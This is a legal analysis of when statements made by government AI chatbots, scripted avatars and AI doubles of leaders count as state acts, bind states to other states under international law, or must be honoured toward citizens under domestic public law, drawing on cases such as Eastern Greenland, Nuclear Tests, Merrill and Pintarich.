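Under Article 7, a government cannot defend itself by saying that a speaker had no permission to make a statement if the speaker was acting officially, as was the customs officer who seized a cargo against orders. In the leading case, *Caire*, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible, although the officers had exceeded their powers, because they acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it.

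The Spanish government gave a practical justification for the rule in 1898. Without the rule, in most cases "there would be no practical way of proving" whether an agent had followed orders. Proof is even harder with AI because the ministry holds the model's instructions and the records of its replies, so a foreign government could not easily check a claim that the model had departed from them. Gaeta has the same worry about weapons, and considers it unacceptable that a state might blame an unlawful attack on software that nobody can explain.

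Whether Article 7 covers a model's error depends on whose conduct the error is. The article applies to organs, persons and entities, and a model is none of these unless domestic law can make it one. Usually, though, a claimant would not need Article 7, because the official who put the ministry's chatbot online had permission to do so and the chatbot's replies are the ministry's own conduct under Article 4. An instruction to the chatbot never to discuss borders would be an internal matter, since it would be very odd if the state were less responsible when a machine failed to follow an instruction than when a clerk did.

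Article 7 applies directly to the people who deploy AI. If a consul connects an unapproved chatbot to the consulate's enquiry line, against orders, the consul is still acting officially and the state is responsible for the replies. The state is not responsible if the consul runs the same chatbot on a personal gardening page. For cases in between, the Commission asks whether the official was acting with apparent authority. It adds that the distinction between official and private conduct may not matter if the conduct recurs, since the state should then have known about it and stopped it. A chatbot that has given foreigners the same unlawful answer for six months would be an example.

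The remaining possible excuse is force majeure, which protects a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily satisfy these conditions after a weapon's error. The excuse seems even weaker for an official chatbot, because a state can't use it if it assumed the risk. A ministry that lets a language model generate unscripted statements in its name has arguably assumed the risk of unexpected ones.

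### Systems run by parties and contractors

A ruling party is not normally an organ of the state, even if its leader heads the government. But in some countries the party governs in practice, and it might count as an organ there because the Commission looks at practice as well as law. Elsewhere, a claimant would probably rely on Article 8, which covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

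The standard for control is high. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had heavily subsidised and supported the contras, a rebel force. But it did not attribute all their acts to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved US "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In *Tadić*, an international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control". The Commission replied that *Tadić* concerned different legal issues, and left the required degree of control to be decided on the facts of each case.

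Under the *Nicaragua* test, a government could pay for most of a party's chatbot without becoming responsible for its replies. But an official instruction to make the chatbot send a particular message would make the government responsible for that message, because either instructions or control is enough under Article 8.

PMX AI shows that attribution to the state can depend heavily on the capacity in which a leader acts. The prime minister's office produced the launch video, so the video was state conduct. It is less certain that PMX AI's replies were. On the known facts, a claimant could argue that Anwar offered the service in an apparently official capacity and kept it under his authority, but those facts do not establish this. If he did, Article 4 would apply and the party's involvement would not matter.

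When a private contractor is involved, whether a statement counts as the state's depends largely on who runs the service. If a company builds a chatbot and a ministry operates it on its own website, the replies are the ministry's. Boutin adds that buying an AI system is itself an act of the state, and that the state must check whether the system can comply with the state's obligations, even when secrecy or technical complexity makes this difficult.

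If the company runs the service independently, the state is much less likely to be responsible. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private person is not generally responsible if that person carries them out unlawfully. The Commission would ask whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. For example, a company hired to explain visa rules might run a chatbot that also told foreigners to leave the country at once. The company could argue that this had nothing to do with its task, but a claimant would reply that a visa service's job is to tell foreigners whether they may stay. If the state had effective control over the service, it would be responsible even if the company had ignored particular instructions.

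A company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state owns the company. In one case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. By the same reasoning, a statement by a national airline's chatbot is not automatically an act of the state.

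These rules give governments a reason to have companies run their chatbots. A ministry would gain little from this if the chatbot still spoke in the ministry's name, because the company would then be like a printer producing the ministry's leaflets. A foreign state would find it much harder to complain about a chatbot that carried only the company's logo, even if it answered from government data.

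### Statements that a state adopts later

Under Article 11, a state must do more than approve of a private statement to adopt it, since governments often express support for things they did not do. A minister who shares a party chatbot's post about a border dispute and adds "well said" has only approved of it. The state adopts the post if the foreign ministry puts the text on its website as the government's position.

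A state's adoption of a statement must be clear, but it can be partial and can be shown through the state's behaviour. Adoption can also resolve doubts about who was in control at the time. The Commission suggests the 1960 capture of Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires as a possible example. Israel's foreign minister called the captors volunteers, but they may have been acting on Israel's instructions all along. If they were not, Israel may have made the capture its own act by what it did afterwards.

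A state would not adopt a private chatbot's statement by staying silent about it, but the silence could itself breach the state's obligations. Boutin argues that states must take reasonable steps to make private AI developers respect human rights, and according to Just Security, states arguably have a duty of care over agents that operate from their territory. The wrongful act would then be the state's failure to intervene, and the chatbot's statement would still not count as an act of the state.

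### Obligations that words alone can breach

Most false or foolish statements breach no international obligation. If a procurement chatbot promises a foreign supplier a contract and the ministry then refuses to honour the promise, both the promise and the refusal are acts of the state. But breaking a contract is not in itself a breach of international law. The supplier's government would need to show something further, such as local courts denying the supplier a fair hearing.

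The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat of force as well as its use, so a threat can be unlawful even if no force follows. *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007) concerned a message from Surinamese patrol boats telling the crew of an oil rig in disputed waters to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences. The arbitral tribunal found that the message was an unlawful threat, although nobody fired a shot.

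The Genocide Convention prohibits direct and public incitement to commit genocide, and the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the convention's prohibitions bind states as well as individuals. The main United Nations treaty on racial discrimination requires states not to let public authorities promote or incite such discrimination.

A state can also breach its trade obligations through informal advice. Governments sometimes steer companies without passing any law. The Commission, citing disputes over Japanese semiconductors and photographic film, treats this "guidance" as clearly attributable to the state. If a trade ministry's AI system advised local firms to avoid foreign suppliers, the government might be in breach even if it had issued no order.

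Failing to warn can be as serious as giving false information. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. If a port authority's AI system told a foreign ship that a mined channel was safe, the state would be at least as likely to be held responsible as if it had said nothing.

### When nobody intended the breach

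A state can breach several of these obligations through a statement that nobody intended. The racial discrimination treaty, for example, refers to authorities that "promote or incite" discrimination and does not expressly require that they do so on purpose. If a government's chatbot told the public not to employ members of a minority, the government could be in breach even if its officials strongly opposed the message.

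When an obligation depends on knowledge, the claimant can point to what the state's officials knew, including officials who did not run the AI system, regardless of what information the model had. If the navy had charted the mines, a claimant could argue that the state knew about them, even if the port authority and its AI had never seen the chart.

Incitement to genocide is the most difficult case. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and international criminal tribunals require a person who incites it to share that intent. The Commission refers to the intention or knowledge of "relevant State organs or agents", and a model is currently neither. If a ministry's chatbot urged people to kill members of a minority, but no official wanted this, a claim of incitement would probably fail.

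The claim would be stronger if an official had designed the chatbot to produce such messages, or had seen the first ones and let them continue because the official wanted the group destroyed. Similarly, Gaeta argues that a commander accused of war crimes may not be able to call a strike unintended after reusing a weapon that had already struck the wrong targets. This reasoning only partly applies to genocide, because an official can know that a system might call for killing without wanting it to happen. The separate duty to prevent genocide would cover some of these cases. It arises once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but a state breaches it only if genocide then takes place.

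The law on threats is less settled. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice discussed threats in terms of a "signalled intention" to use force. The Surinamese officer in charge testified that he had no instructions to use force against the rig, but the tribunal still found that there had been a threat. This suggests that the message matters more than any plan behind it, but a person had chosen to send that message. No international court appears to have decided whether a statement can be a threat if nobody chose the words.

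There is a good argument for judging an AI-generated message by how it would reasonably appear to the state that receives it. A government that gets an ultimatum from its neighbour's defence ministry may have to mobilise before it can find out whether a person wrote it. A quick public retraction should count in the sender's favour, at least if it arrives before anyone has acted on the threat.

Marques, writing in March 2026 about cyber operations, argues that opaque AI systems are shifting international law's focus from intention to effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. Under this approach, a state that deployed a system without adequate testing or supervision would be responsible for the foreseeable results, including those of well-known methods of manipulating AI models.

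The approach works better for cyberattacks than for speech. A court can compare the damage from a cyberattack with the damage from a bomb, but a threat may be unlawful without damaging anything. Foreseeability also cannot replace intent where a treaty expressly requires intent. It is more useful where the obligation is to take reasonable care. Any government that opens a chatbot to the public should expect some users to provoke it, as users did with PMX AI almost immediately, so the government would struggle to call the outcome unforeseeable.

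### Responsibility for a statement and power to commit the state

Attribution does not determine who can make promises for a state. The Commission notes that the rules giving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers their special authority "have nothing to do with attribution for the purposes of State responsibility".

A provincial land office's chatbot could put its country in breach of an investment treaty by unlawfully refusing to register a foreign company's property. If the same chatbot promised the company's home government that the country would never expropriate foreign land, the promise would also be an act of the state, but the land office has no power to commit the country to it. An AI double of a prime minister has the face and voice of someone who can commit the state, but the rules on attribution do not determine whether the double has that power.

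## When an AI's statement can commit a state to other states

Under the International Law Commission's guiding principles, a unilateral declaration binds a state only if it is made publicly, with the intention to be bound, by a speaker with authority, and in clear and specific terms. The Commission wrote these conditions with human speakers in mind.

An AI double of a prime minister can easily make a clear public statement. If no official decided to promise anything, it is much harder to show that the state intended the promise or that the double had authority to make it.

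### What the four conditions require

A declaration can be oral or written, and it can address the whole world, a single state or a body that is not a state. In 1988 the King of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank in a public speech, which the Commission regards as addressed to the international community, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. A declaration does not always have to be public, since the Commission accepts examples from private exchanges between two governments about matters that concerned only them.

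Judges interpret a declaration by starting with its text, then considering the circumstances and how other states reacted. If they doubt how far a promise extends, they read it narrowly. A declaration is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide. A state also can't use a declaration to impose duties on other states, so if a prime minister's AI double announced that neighbouring countries had to close their ports, they could ignore it.

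Intention is the hardest condition to establish. The Commission concedes that it is often hard to tell whether a state's obligation comes from the intent it expressed or from the expectations it raised. This distinction rarely matters with a human minister, because a minister who makes a solemn promise usually intends others to rely on it, but a chatbot can raise expectations that nobody in the government intended.

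### How judges have applied the test to human speakers

In July 1919 a Danish diplomat told Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark wanted other countries to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland. He added that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago. Eight days later Ihlen replied that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". Norway nevertheless declared in 1931 that it was occupying part of eastern Greenland.

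Denmark took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In *Eastern Greenland* (1933), the judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply from a foreign minister, on a matter within his province, "is binding upon the country to which the Minister belongs". The promise was binding even though Norway had refused in 1921 to confirm it in writing. Lawyers still argue about whether Ihlen's reply was unilateral, since Denmark had made an offer concerning Spitsbergen.

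The French statements of 1974 were less direct. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In June the French president's office said that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. France added in a note to New Zealand that the summer tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events". The president, the foreign minister and the defence minister then made further statements at press conferences, on television and at the United Nations.

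The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France's public statements amounted to a binding undertaking, although Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate that the French foreign minister's speech fell "far short of an undertaking". The Court read the statements as a whole and found that the later ones had removed any doubt left by the words "in the normal course of events". France "was bound to assume that other States might take note" of them and rely on them. A state's intention "is to be ascertained by interpretation of the act", so the Court did not try to find out what the French president privately thought.

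A president's clear statement does not always bind the state, however. After Mali and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) fought over their border in December 1974, African states set up a commission to mediate. Mali's president told Agence France-Presse that even if the commission put the frontier through Bamako, Mali's capital, "my Government will comply with the decision". When Burkina Faso later tried to hold Mali to this, Mali replied that the remark was "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

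In the *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)*, a chamber of the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the remark did not bind Mali. "[I]t all depends on the intention of the State in question", the judges wrote, and they called for "even greater caution" when a declaration has no particular recipient. They based their decision on the fact that the two countries could have accepted the commission's findings by "the normal method", a formal agreement, rather than on the remark being a joke. France's position in 1974 was different, because negotiating a settlement with each country that had sued it would have undermined its claim that the tests were lawful.

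The last case concerned a minister with a narrower portfolio. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention but had not accepted the clause that lets the International Court of Justice hear disputes under it. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a United Nations human rights meeting that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was suing Rwanda, argued that this statement committed Rwanda to accept the Court's jurisdiction. Rwanda answered that a justice minister could not bind it.

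In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice rejected Rwanda's argument that a statement by its justice minister could not bind it. The Court said that modern states increasingly authorise representatives other than their leaders and foreign ministers to bind them within their own fields, and that this may be true of ministers with technical portfolios "and even of certain officials". It still found that this statement did not commit Rwanda, because it was too vague. The minister had described general policy without mentioning the Genocide Convention or giving a date.

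### A minister's promise read by an avatar

Suppose a country has been test-firing missiles into waters where its neighbours fish, and one neighbour has sued. The foreign minister approves a statement containing the sentence "We will conduct no further tests". The ministry's scripted avatar reads the statement in a video on the ministry's official channel.

The statement is plainly public. The lawsuit makes clear which tests it refers to, although the statement does not name them. In 1974 the International Court of Justice likewise presumed that the French statements concerned the tests then before it. "No further tests" is also firmer than the Rwandan minister's "shortly", because it leaves no later step for the government to take. Judges read such promises narrowly, so this one would probably cover the missile launches in dispute but not, for example, ground tests of rocket engines.

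On these facts, the promise would very likely bind the state, because the avatar makes no difference to intention or authority. The foreign minister chose to make a formal announcement on a subject that was before a court, and foreign ministers can commit their states by virtue of their office. The avatar needs no authority of its own because it only delivers the minister's words, as a press secretary might. The International Court of Justice has held that "the question of form is not decisive".

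The result could be different if another minister had approved the text. The French defence minister's statements counted as France's in 1974 because he was acting under the president's authority. A transport minister who promised an end to missile tests without the cabinet's knowledge would be speaking outside the transport portfolio, and using an avatar would not supply the missing authority.

Foreign governments may also have reason to check a statement that falls outside an avatar's usual job. According to Ukrinform's *MFA Ukraine presents “digital spokesperson” for consular affairs*, Victoria Shi's job is to give official comments for the foreign ministry's consular service. If such an avatar announced the end of a missile programme, other governments would be wise to look for the written statement before relying on the announcement.

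The written statement would also matter if the video contained a production error. Suppose the minister approved "no further tests this year" and the video left out the last two words. The minister never agreed to a permanent ban, and the approved text would be the best evidence of what the state meant to promise. The state's position would be weaker if it had published only the video, and weaker still if it had noticed the mistake and left the video online.

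### The same promise from an interactive double

Now suppose the prime minister's AI double, which composes its own answers, takes questions from journalists on the government's website. A reporter asks whether the missile tests are over, and the double replies, "We will conduct no further tests", although the government has not decided to end them.

Once the reporter publishes the answer, it is again easy to show that the statement was public. Several of the French statements were made at press conferences and in a television interview, and a government that invites journalists to question its AI double has little reason to object when they quote it. The wording is as clear as before, and the reporter's question supplies the context.

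Clarity could still be a problem, because the double might answer the next reporter differently. If judges considered its answers together, as they did the French statements, forty identical replies would look like settled policy. But a single reply saying the government was keeping its options open would create doubt, which would favour the state.

It is much less clear whether the state intended the promise. A neighbouring state could argue that judges interpret the statement itself, so it does not matter that nobody in the government had this promise in mind. On this argument, a government that has its leader's double answer questions about defence policy must expect other states to take note of the answers, just as France had to. The neighbour could add that it cannot tell whether a minister approved a particular reply.

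The argument that the state is not bound is stronger. In 1974 the Court was interpreting announcements of a real decision. It found that the French president, "in deciding upon the effective cessation of atmospheric tests, gave an undertaking". In the missile example there was no decision. The caution of the *Frontier Dispute* judges also helps the state, because if a president's own words to a journalist did not bind Mali, words that a president never chose should be less likely to bind a state, particularly if the two governments could have signed an agreement.

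The case is harder if the cabinet had secretly decided to stop the tests and the double had found the decision in internal papers. The reply would then be accurate, but a decision to stop testing is not yet a promise to other countries. In *Armed Activities*, a roughly comparable case, Rwanda had adopted a decree in 1995 withdrawing all its reservations to treaties and had published it in its official journal. The Court held that the decree did not withdraw the reservation at issue internationally because Rwanda had never notified the other states. That rule is specific to treaties, but it shows why judges might hesitate to treat a leaked decision as a commitment.

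It is also unclear whether an AI double has authority to bind a state. The Court has said that prime ministers represent their states "merely by virtue of exercising their functions". A double imitates the prime minister but exercises none of those functions. The Commission's principles let a state authorise other "persons" to bind it in particular fields, but that term does not obviously include software. A claimant would probably point to how the government presented the system. The description of PMX AI as "a digital extension of myself" would be useful evidence, although most governments would read it as publicity.

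If the double is the prime minister's tool, as the instrument view holds, then the prime minister's own authority covers whatever it says. This removes the doubt about authority but not the doubt about intention, because a statement made through a tool is a promise only if somebody used the tool to make one. The avatar's operators used it to announce a decision, while the double's operators used it to answer questions.

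The double's reply would therefore probably not bind the state on its own. If the real prime minister repeated it at a press conference the next day, the state could be bound, because someone with authority would then have adopted the words.

No international court appears to have decided whether an AI's statement can commit a state to other states, and scholars have written little about it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of International Lawmaking* (Adelmant, Sun and Streinz, 2025) is a panel discussion on the wider subject. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would refuse to break a chosen treaty, but largely leaves aside the use of AI to negotiate or draft treaties. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) comes closer to the problem of authority. It describes simulated assemblies of language models that draft constitutional rules, and concludes that they only approximate the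 founding of a legal order because they have no sovereign political agency or democratic mandate. The same lack of a mandate counts against an AI-generated representative's authority to commit a state.

### Taking a promise back

A state cannot arbitrarily revoke a declaration that binds it. The Commission lists three considerations for deciding whether a revocation is arbitrary: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far other states have relied on the declaration, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The list is open-ended, but the Commission ties the last consideration to the narrow treaty rule on changed circumstances.

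If the neighbour dropped its lawsuit because of the minister's statement, the government could not simply resume testing when the missiles became popular at home. It would have a better case for resuming if the statement had said that the ban would last only while peace talks continued, and the talks had since collapsed.

A government that disowns its double's reply is in a different position, because it is denying that it ever made a promise. Arguing instead that the double's malfunction was a change of circumstances would be a mistake, because nothing outside the system changed and the government would be conceding that there had been a promise to revoke.

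A notice beside the double stating that its answers do not commit the government would be good evidence against an intention to be bound. The same notice under the avatar's video would be less convincing, because the foreign minister would be making a formal promise while disclaiming it. The notice would also make the statement less useful to the government, which presumably wanted the neighbours to believe it.

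### Why an AI cannot hold full powers

Treaties have stricter rules about who can represent a state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines "full powers" as a document from a state's competent authority "designating a person or persons to represent the State" in making a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without it, but normally needs it to sign the treaty.

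An AI system cannot hold full powers under this definition because it is not a person. If a government issued a document naming its chatbot as its representative, the document would not be full powers in the Convention's sense, and other governments could refuse to accept it. The Convention also lets states dispense with the document if their practice or the circumstances show that they meant to treat someone as a representative, but this exception also refers to a person.

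AI could still have a part in concluding a treaty. States can express consent by any means they agree on, so two governments could agree that a treaty would take effect when their computer systems exchanged a particular message. The systems would carry out a procedure that authorised people had chosen, which is closer to an avatar reading an approved text than to a double improvising an answer.

If someone without authority purports to conclude a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. By analogy, a foreign ministry could disown a treaty that its chatbot had agreed to, or confirm it if the terms were good. The other government would take a considerable risk by acting on the treaty before the ministry confirmed it.

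### Manifest lack of authority and error

A state sometimes claims that its representative broke domestic law by agreeing to a treaty. Under Article 46 of the Convention, this defence works only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. In Cameroon v. Nigeria (2002), the International Court of Justice added that limits on a head of state's power to sign treaties are not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised them.

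Declarations have raised the same problem. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. It was later annulled under Colombian law because the minister had no power to make the commitment, but the Commission records that Colombia did not challenge it internationally. Some people also considered the King of Jordan's speech ultra vires (beyond his legal powers) until Jordan confirmed it through later domestic acts.

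In his dissent in *Eastern Greenland*, Judge Dionisio Anzilotti wrote that if Norwegian law required anyone else's consent, Norway's foreign minister, Ihlen, had a duty to get it before answering, and Denmark did not have to worry about it. Similarly, a ministry could not easily excuse an avatar's statement by pointing to a missed internal approval if the foreign minister had authorised the text.

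The rule is more favorable to a state whose AI double has exceeded its authority. A careful government would know that countries do not normally give up territory through a chatbot, so the lack of authority should be obvious. A secret instruction to the model, such as "never discuss borders", would not help the state's case, because other states could not see it. Under Article 47 of the Convention, a state can likewise rely on special limits on a human negotiator's authority only if it told the other negotiating states about them beforehand.

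The defence of error in Article 48 covers only a mistake about a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. If a double wrongly promises to stop missile tests, that is not this kind of mistake, because the government never consented to the promise.

The defence fits better when AI misleads the human who makes the promise. A foreign minister might renounce a claim to a reef because an AI-generated survey wrongly placed it outside the country's waters. Even then, the state would probably lose if it had contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it, and failing to check the survey could easily count as contributing. Norway made a similar argument in 1933, saying that Ihlen had not known that Denmark would extend its trade monopoly across Greenland. The judges found it hard to believe that Norway could not have foreseen this.

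### Estoppel and silence after an error

A neighbouring state that cannot show that the speaking state intended to make a promise may still have a claim in estoppel if it reasonably relied on the statement to its detriment. In a 1984 judgment involving Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice said the relying state must have been led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice". The International Law Commission borrowed those words for its rule on revoking declarations.

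The Commission's principles cover only formal declarations that a state makes with the intent to take on an obligation, so a double's mistaken promise would fall mostly outside them. The preamble notes that informal conduct, including silence, may also bind a state when others can reasonably rely on it, but the principles do not otherwise settle how estoppel works. The special rapporteur Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño examined silence and estoppel in a 2004 report, according to the United Nations guide to the Commission's work.

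Suppose that, after the double says the missile tests are over, the neighbour cancels an order for coastal radar and pays the manufacturer a penalty. Its reliance would look careless if it cancelled within an hour of reading a screenshot. A government making a large defence decision would normally ask the other state's foreign ministry to confirm the statement. If the ministry did, the neighbour would have a human promise and might not need estoppel, but if the ministry refused, it could no longer reasonably rely on the double.

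The claim becomes much stronger if the government knows about the reply and says nothing. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a map by not objecting to it for many years. French officers had drawn the map, which put the temple in Cambodia, then under French rule, and the authorities of Siam, now Thailand, had received it. The Court also rejected Thailand's argument that it had been mistaken about the map, because Siamese officials could have seen where the line ran.

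A government may not notice one wrong chatbot answer among thousands, unlike a map that its officials have studied. Its silence should count only from when it knew of the answer, or when the answer was so widely reported that the government must have known. In the missile example, this might be the morning the interview appeared on the front pages, especially if the neighbour publicly welcomed the news. The government would then have good reason to respond within days, before the neighbour cancelled its radar.

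Deleting the interview might not be enough, because the neighbour could miss the deletion or take it for a technical fault. A public correction that quoted the false sentence would be better, and a direct message to the neighbour would be safer still. In 1974 the French defence minister said that other governments could learn of France's decision through the press. By the same logic, a prominent correction in the press should usually be enough to tell them that a promise was never made.

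A disclaimer that the double's answers are not official does not entirely solve this problem for governments. It makes early reliance on those answers less reasonable, but it counts for less if officials repeat them, or if officials say nothing when they see a neighbouring state act on one because the misunderstanding suits them. Estoppel exists largely to stop a state from benefiting in this way.

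### AI statements as evidence of customary law

States also make international law together through custom. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* require a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). A state that lets foreign ships through a strait out of courtesy contributes to the practice but does not show that it considers itself legally obliged to.

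Official statements can be evidence of either element of customary international law, state practice or *opinio juris*. According to *The methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, a growing number of states have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, and many of those statements clearly express *opinio juris*. If a scripted avatar read out such a position paper, the video would have the same value as evidence as the paper, because officials would have settled the legal view.

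An answer that an AI double composed is much weaker evidence of *opinio juris*. Suppose a coastguard's chatbot tells a foreign yacht that international law requires it to ask permission before passing through coastal waters. The model may have taken this from an old textbook or invented it. Unless officials reviewed the answer or kept giving it themselves, it reveals little about what the state believes the law to be.

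The chatbot's messages could have more value as evidence of state practice. If the coastguard also stopped yachts that had not asked permission, the stops would be state practice, and the messages would help show how the policy worked. *Treaty-Following AI* tentatively suggests that the actions of AI agents might contribute to evidence of state practice if the law clearly attributed those actions to the states deploying them. A chatbot that gave different captains different answers would contribute less, because the Commission allows less weight to be given to inconsistent practice.

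How other states respond may matter more than who wrote the original statement. In 1945 President Truman claimed rights for the United States over its continental shelf, the seabed extending from its coast. Other countries made similar claims, and the idea entered a treaty in 1958. The International Court of Justice later described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the continental shelf. If governments deliberately copied a claim that a chatbot had invented, their own conduct could help create a legal rule.

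Scholars have recently paid more attention to using AI to find customary international law than to AI-generated statements as evidence of it. *Invisible Threads of Judicial Dialogue* (2025), for example, explores how AI and network analysis could help lawyers identify customary rules in large collections of legal texts. But a tool that gathers statements from government websites might count a chatbot's improvised answer as a state's considered legal view, and thousands of copies of that answer as a consistent practice. Lawyers who use such tools will need to know which statements an official approved, and government websites may not currently include that information.

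## When a government must honour what its AI tells citizens

A citizen who relied on what a government chatbot said has to bring a claim under their country's public law, which is often less generous than the private law that applies to firms. Suppose a pensions agency's chatbot tells a 58-year-old widow that she qualifies for a payment, but the statute reserves it for people over 60. If an insurance company's chatbot made the same mistake, the company could choose to pay her anyway, and a court might order it to. The agency has only the powers the legislature gave it, so it may have no lawful way to pay.

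An official cannot enlarge the powers a statute grants by misreading it. Otherwise, a clerk or chatbot that misread a statute could in effect amend it.

### Mistaken official advice in the United States

In March 1945 a farming family in Idaho applied to a federal agency to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee acting for the agency that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which they had already planted with winter wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought then destroyed most of it, and the agency refused to pay for the reseeded wheat because its regulations excluded such wheat.

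The farmers lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). The majority held that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that its agent acted without authority. Edison's company had lost its dispute with the singers because it kept its unusual restriction on their pay private, but the crop insurance agency had published its restriction in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so it bound even farmers who had never seen it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that people who deal with the government may have to "turn square corners", but "there is no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street". He thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what the Federal Register contained.

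Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, had an even more sympathetic case. He drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Before accepting overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist described a rule that Congress had repealed in 1982 and gave him an official form stating the same rule. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the pension scheme, had written the form in 1981, when it was accurate. Richmond earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

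In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order OPM to pay benefits that Richmond had lost by relying on a federal employee's bad advice. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised it by law, and Congress had excluded people who earned as much as Richmond. If bad advice could create a right to be paid, officials could spend public money against Congress's wishes. Richmond could not easily have sued for damages instead, because the statute that allows many claims against the federal government excludes claims for misrepresentation.

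A chatbot that took its answers from an outdated manual could easily repeat the specialist's mistake, and the user would lose for the same reason. The Court left open whether estoppel might ever succeed against the government in a case that did not involve public money, but it noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

Americans have more protection when the government tries to punish them for following its advice. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned convictions for refusals that relied on this advice. A shopkeeper prosecuted for doing what a city chatbot had said was legal could make a similar argument, although no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer counts as official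 advice for this purpose.

### Legitimate expectation in England

English courts also refuse to let officials exceed their powers, but they give citizens more help when an authority could lawfully have kept its promise. Under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*, a court can stop a public authority from breaking a promise or departing from a settled practice if that would be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power.

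The leading case is *Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had persuaded Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, to move into a new care facility by promising that it would be her home for life. Five years later it decided to close the facility to save money. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because the authority had the power to keep the facility open and no sufficient public reason to close it.

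The promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. A notice telling users to check a chatbot's answers elsewhere is a qualification, and would often defeat the claim. In tax cases, English judges have also required people who want to rely on official advice to disclose all the relevant facts when they ask for it. This condition is difficult to apply when the chatbot asks the questions, because a user who answers them all honestly may not know that an important one was missing.

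*Coughlan* involved only a handful of residents, and the judges expected most enforceable promises of this kind to concern one or a few people. A chatbot might give the same wrong answer to 50,000 people. The cost of honouring them all would give an authority a stronger reason to break its word, even though it had misled far more people.

The doctrine would not help the widow whose pension the statute forbids. In *Rowland v. Environment Agency* (2003), river authorities had treated a stretch of the Thames as private for decades, and its owner had relied on this. The Court of Appeal held that the public could still use the river because the authorities had no power to take that right away. In the same year, however, the European Court of Human Rights awarded compensation to a tenant in *Stretch v. United Kingdom*. His council had granted him an option to renew his lease, then refused to honour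 the option because the council had lacked the power to grant it. The compensation spared him some of the cost of the council's mistake, though he did not get the new lease.

### The tax letter that nobody decided to send

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so that he could show them to his bank.

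Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer generated a letter, which went out without Celantano reading it. It contained the sentence "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. ANZ Bank lent Pintarich money based on the letter, and he paid the tax office on time. The tax office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90.

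The office later cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled nearly all of it and that the office could not decide the matter again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally read as a settlement of the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one.

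Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter was an objective manifestation, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than $75,000, when he had legal authority to cancel all of it. The law allowed the result Pintarich wanted, unlike in Richmond's case, but he lost because nobody had decided to cancel the interest.

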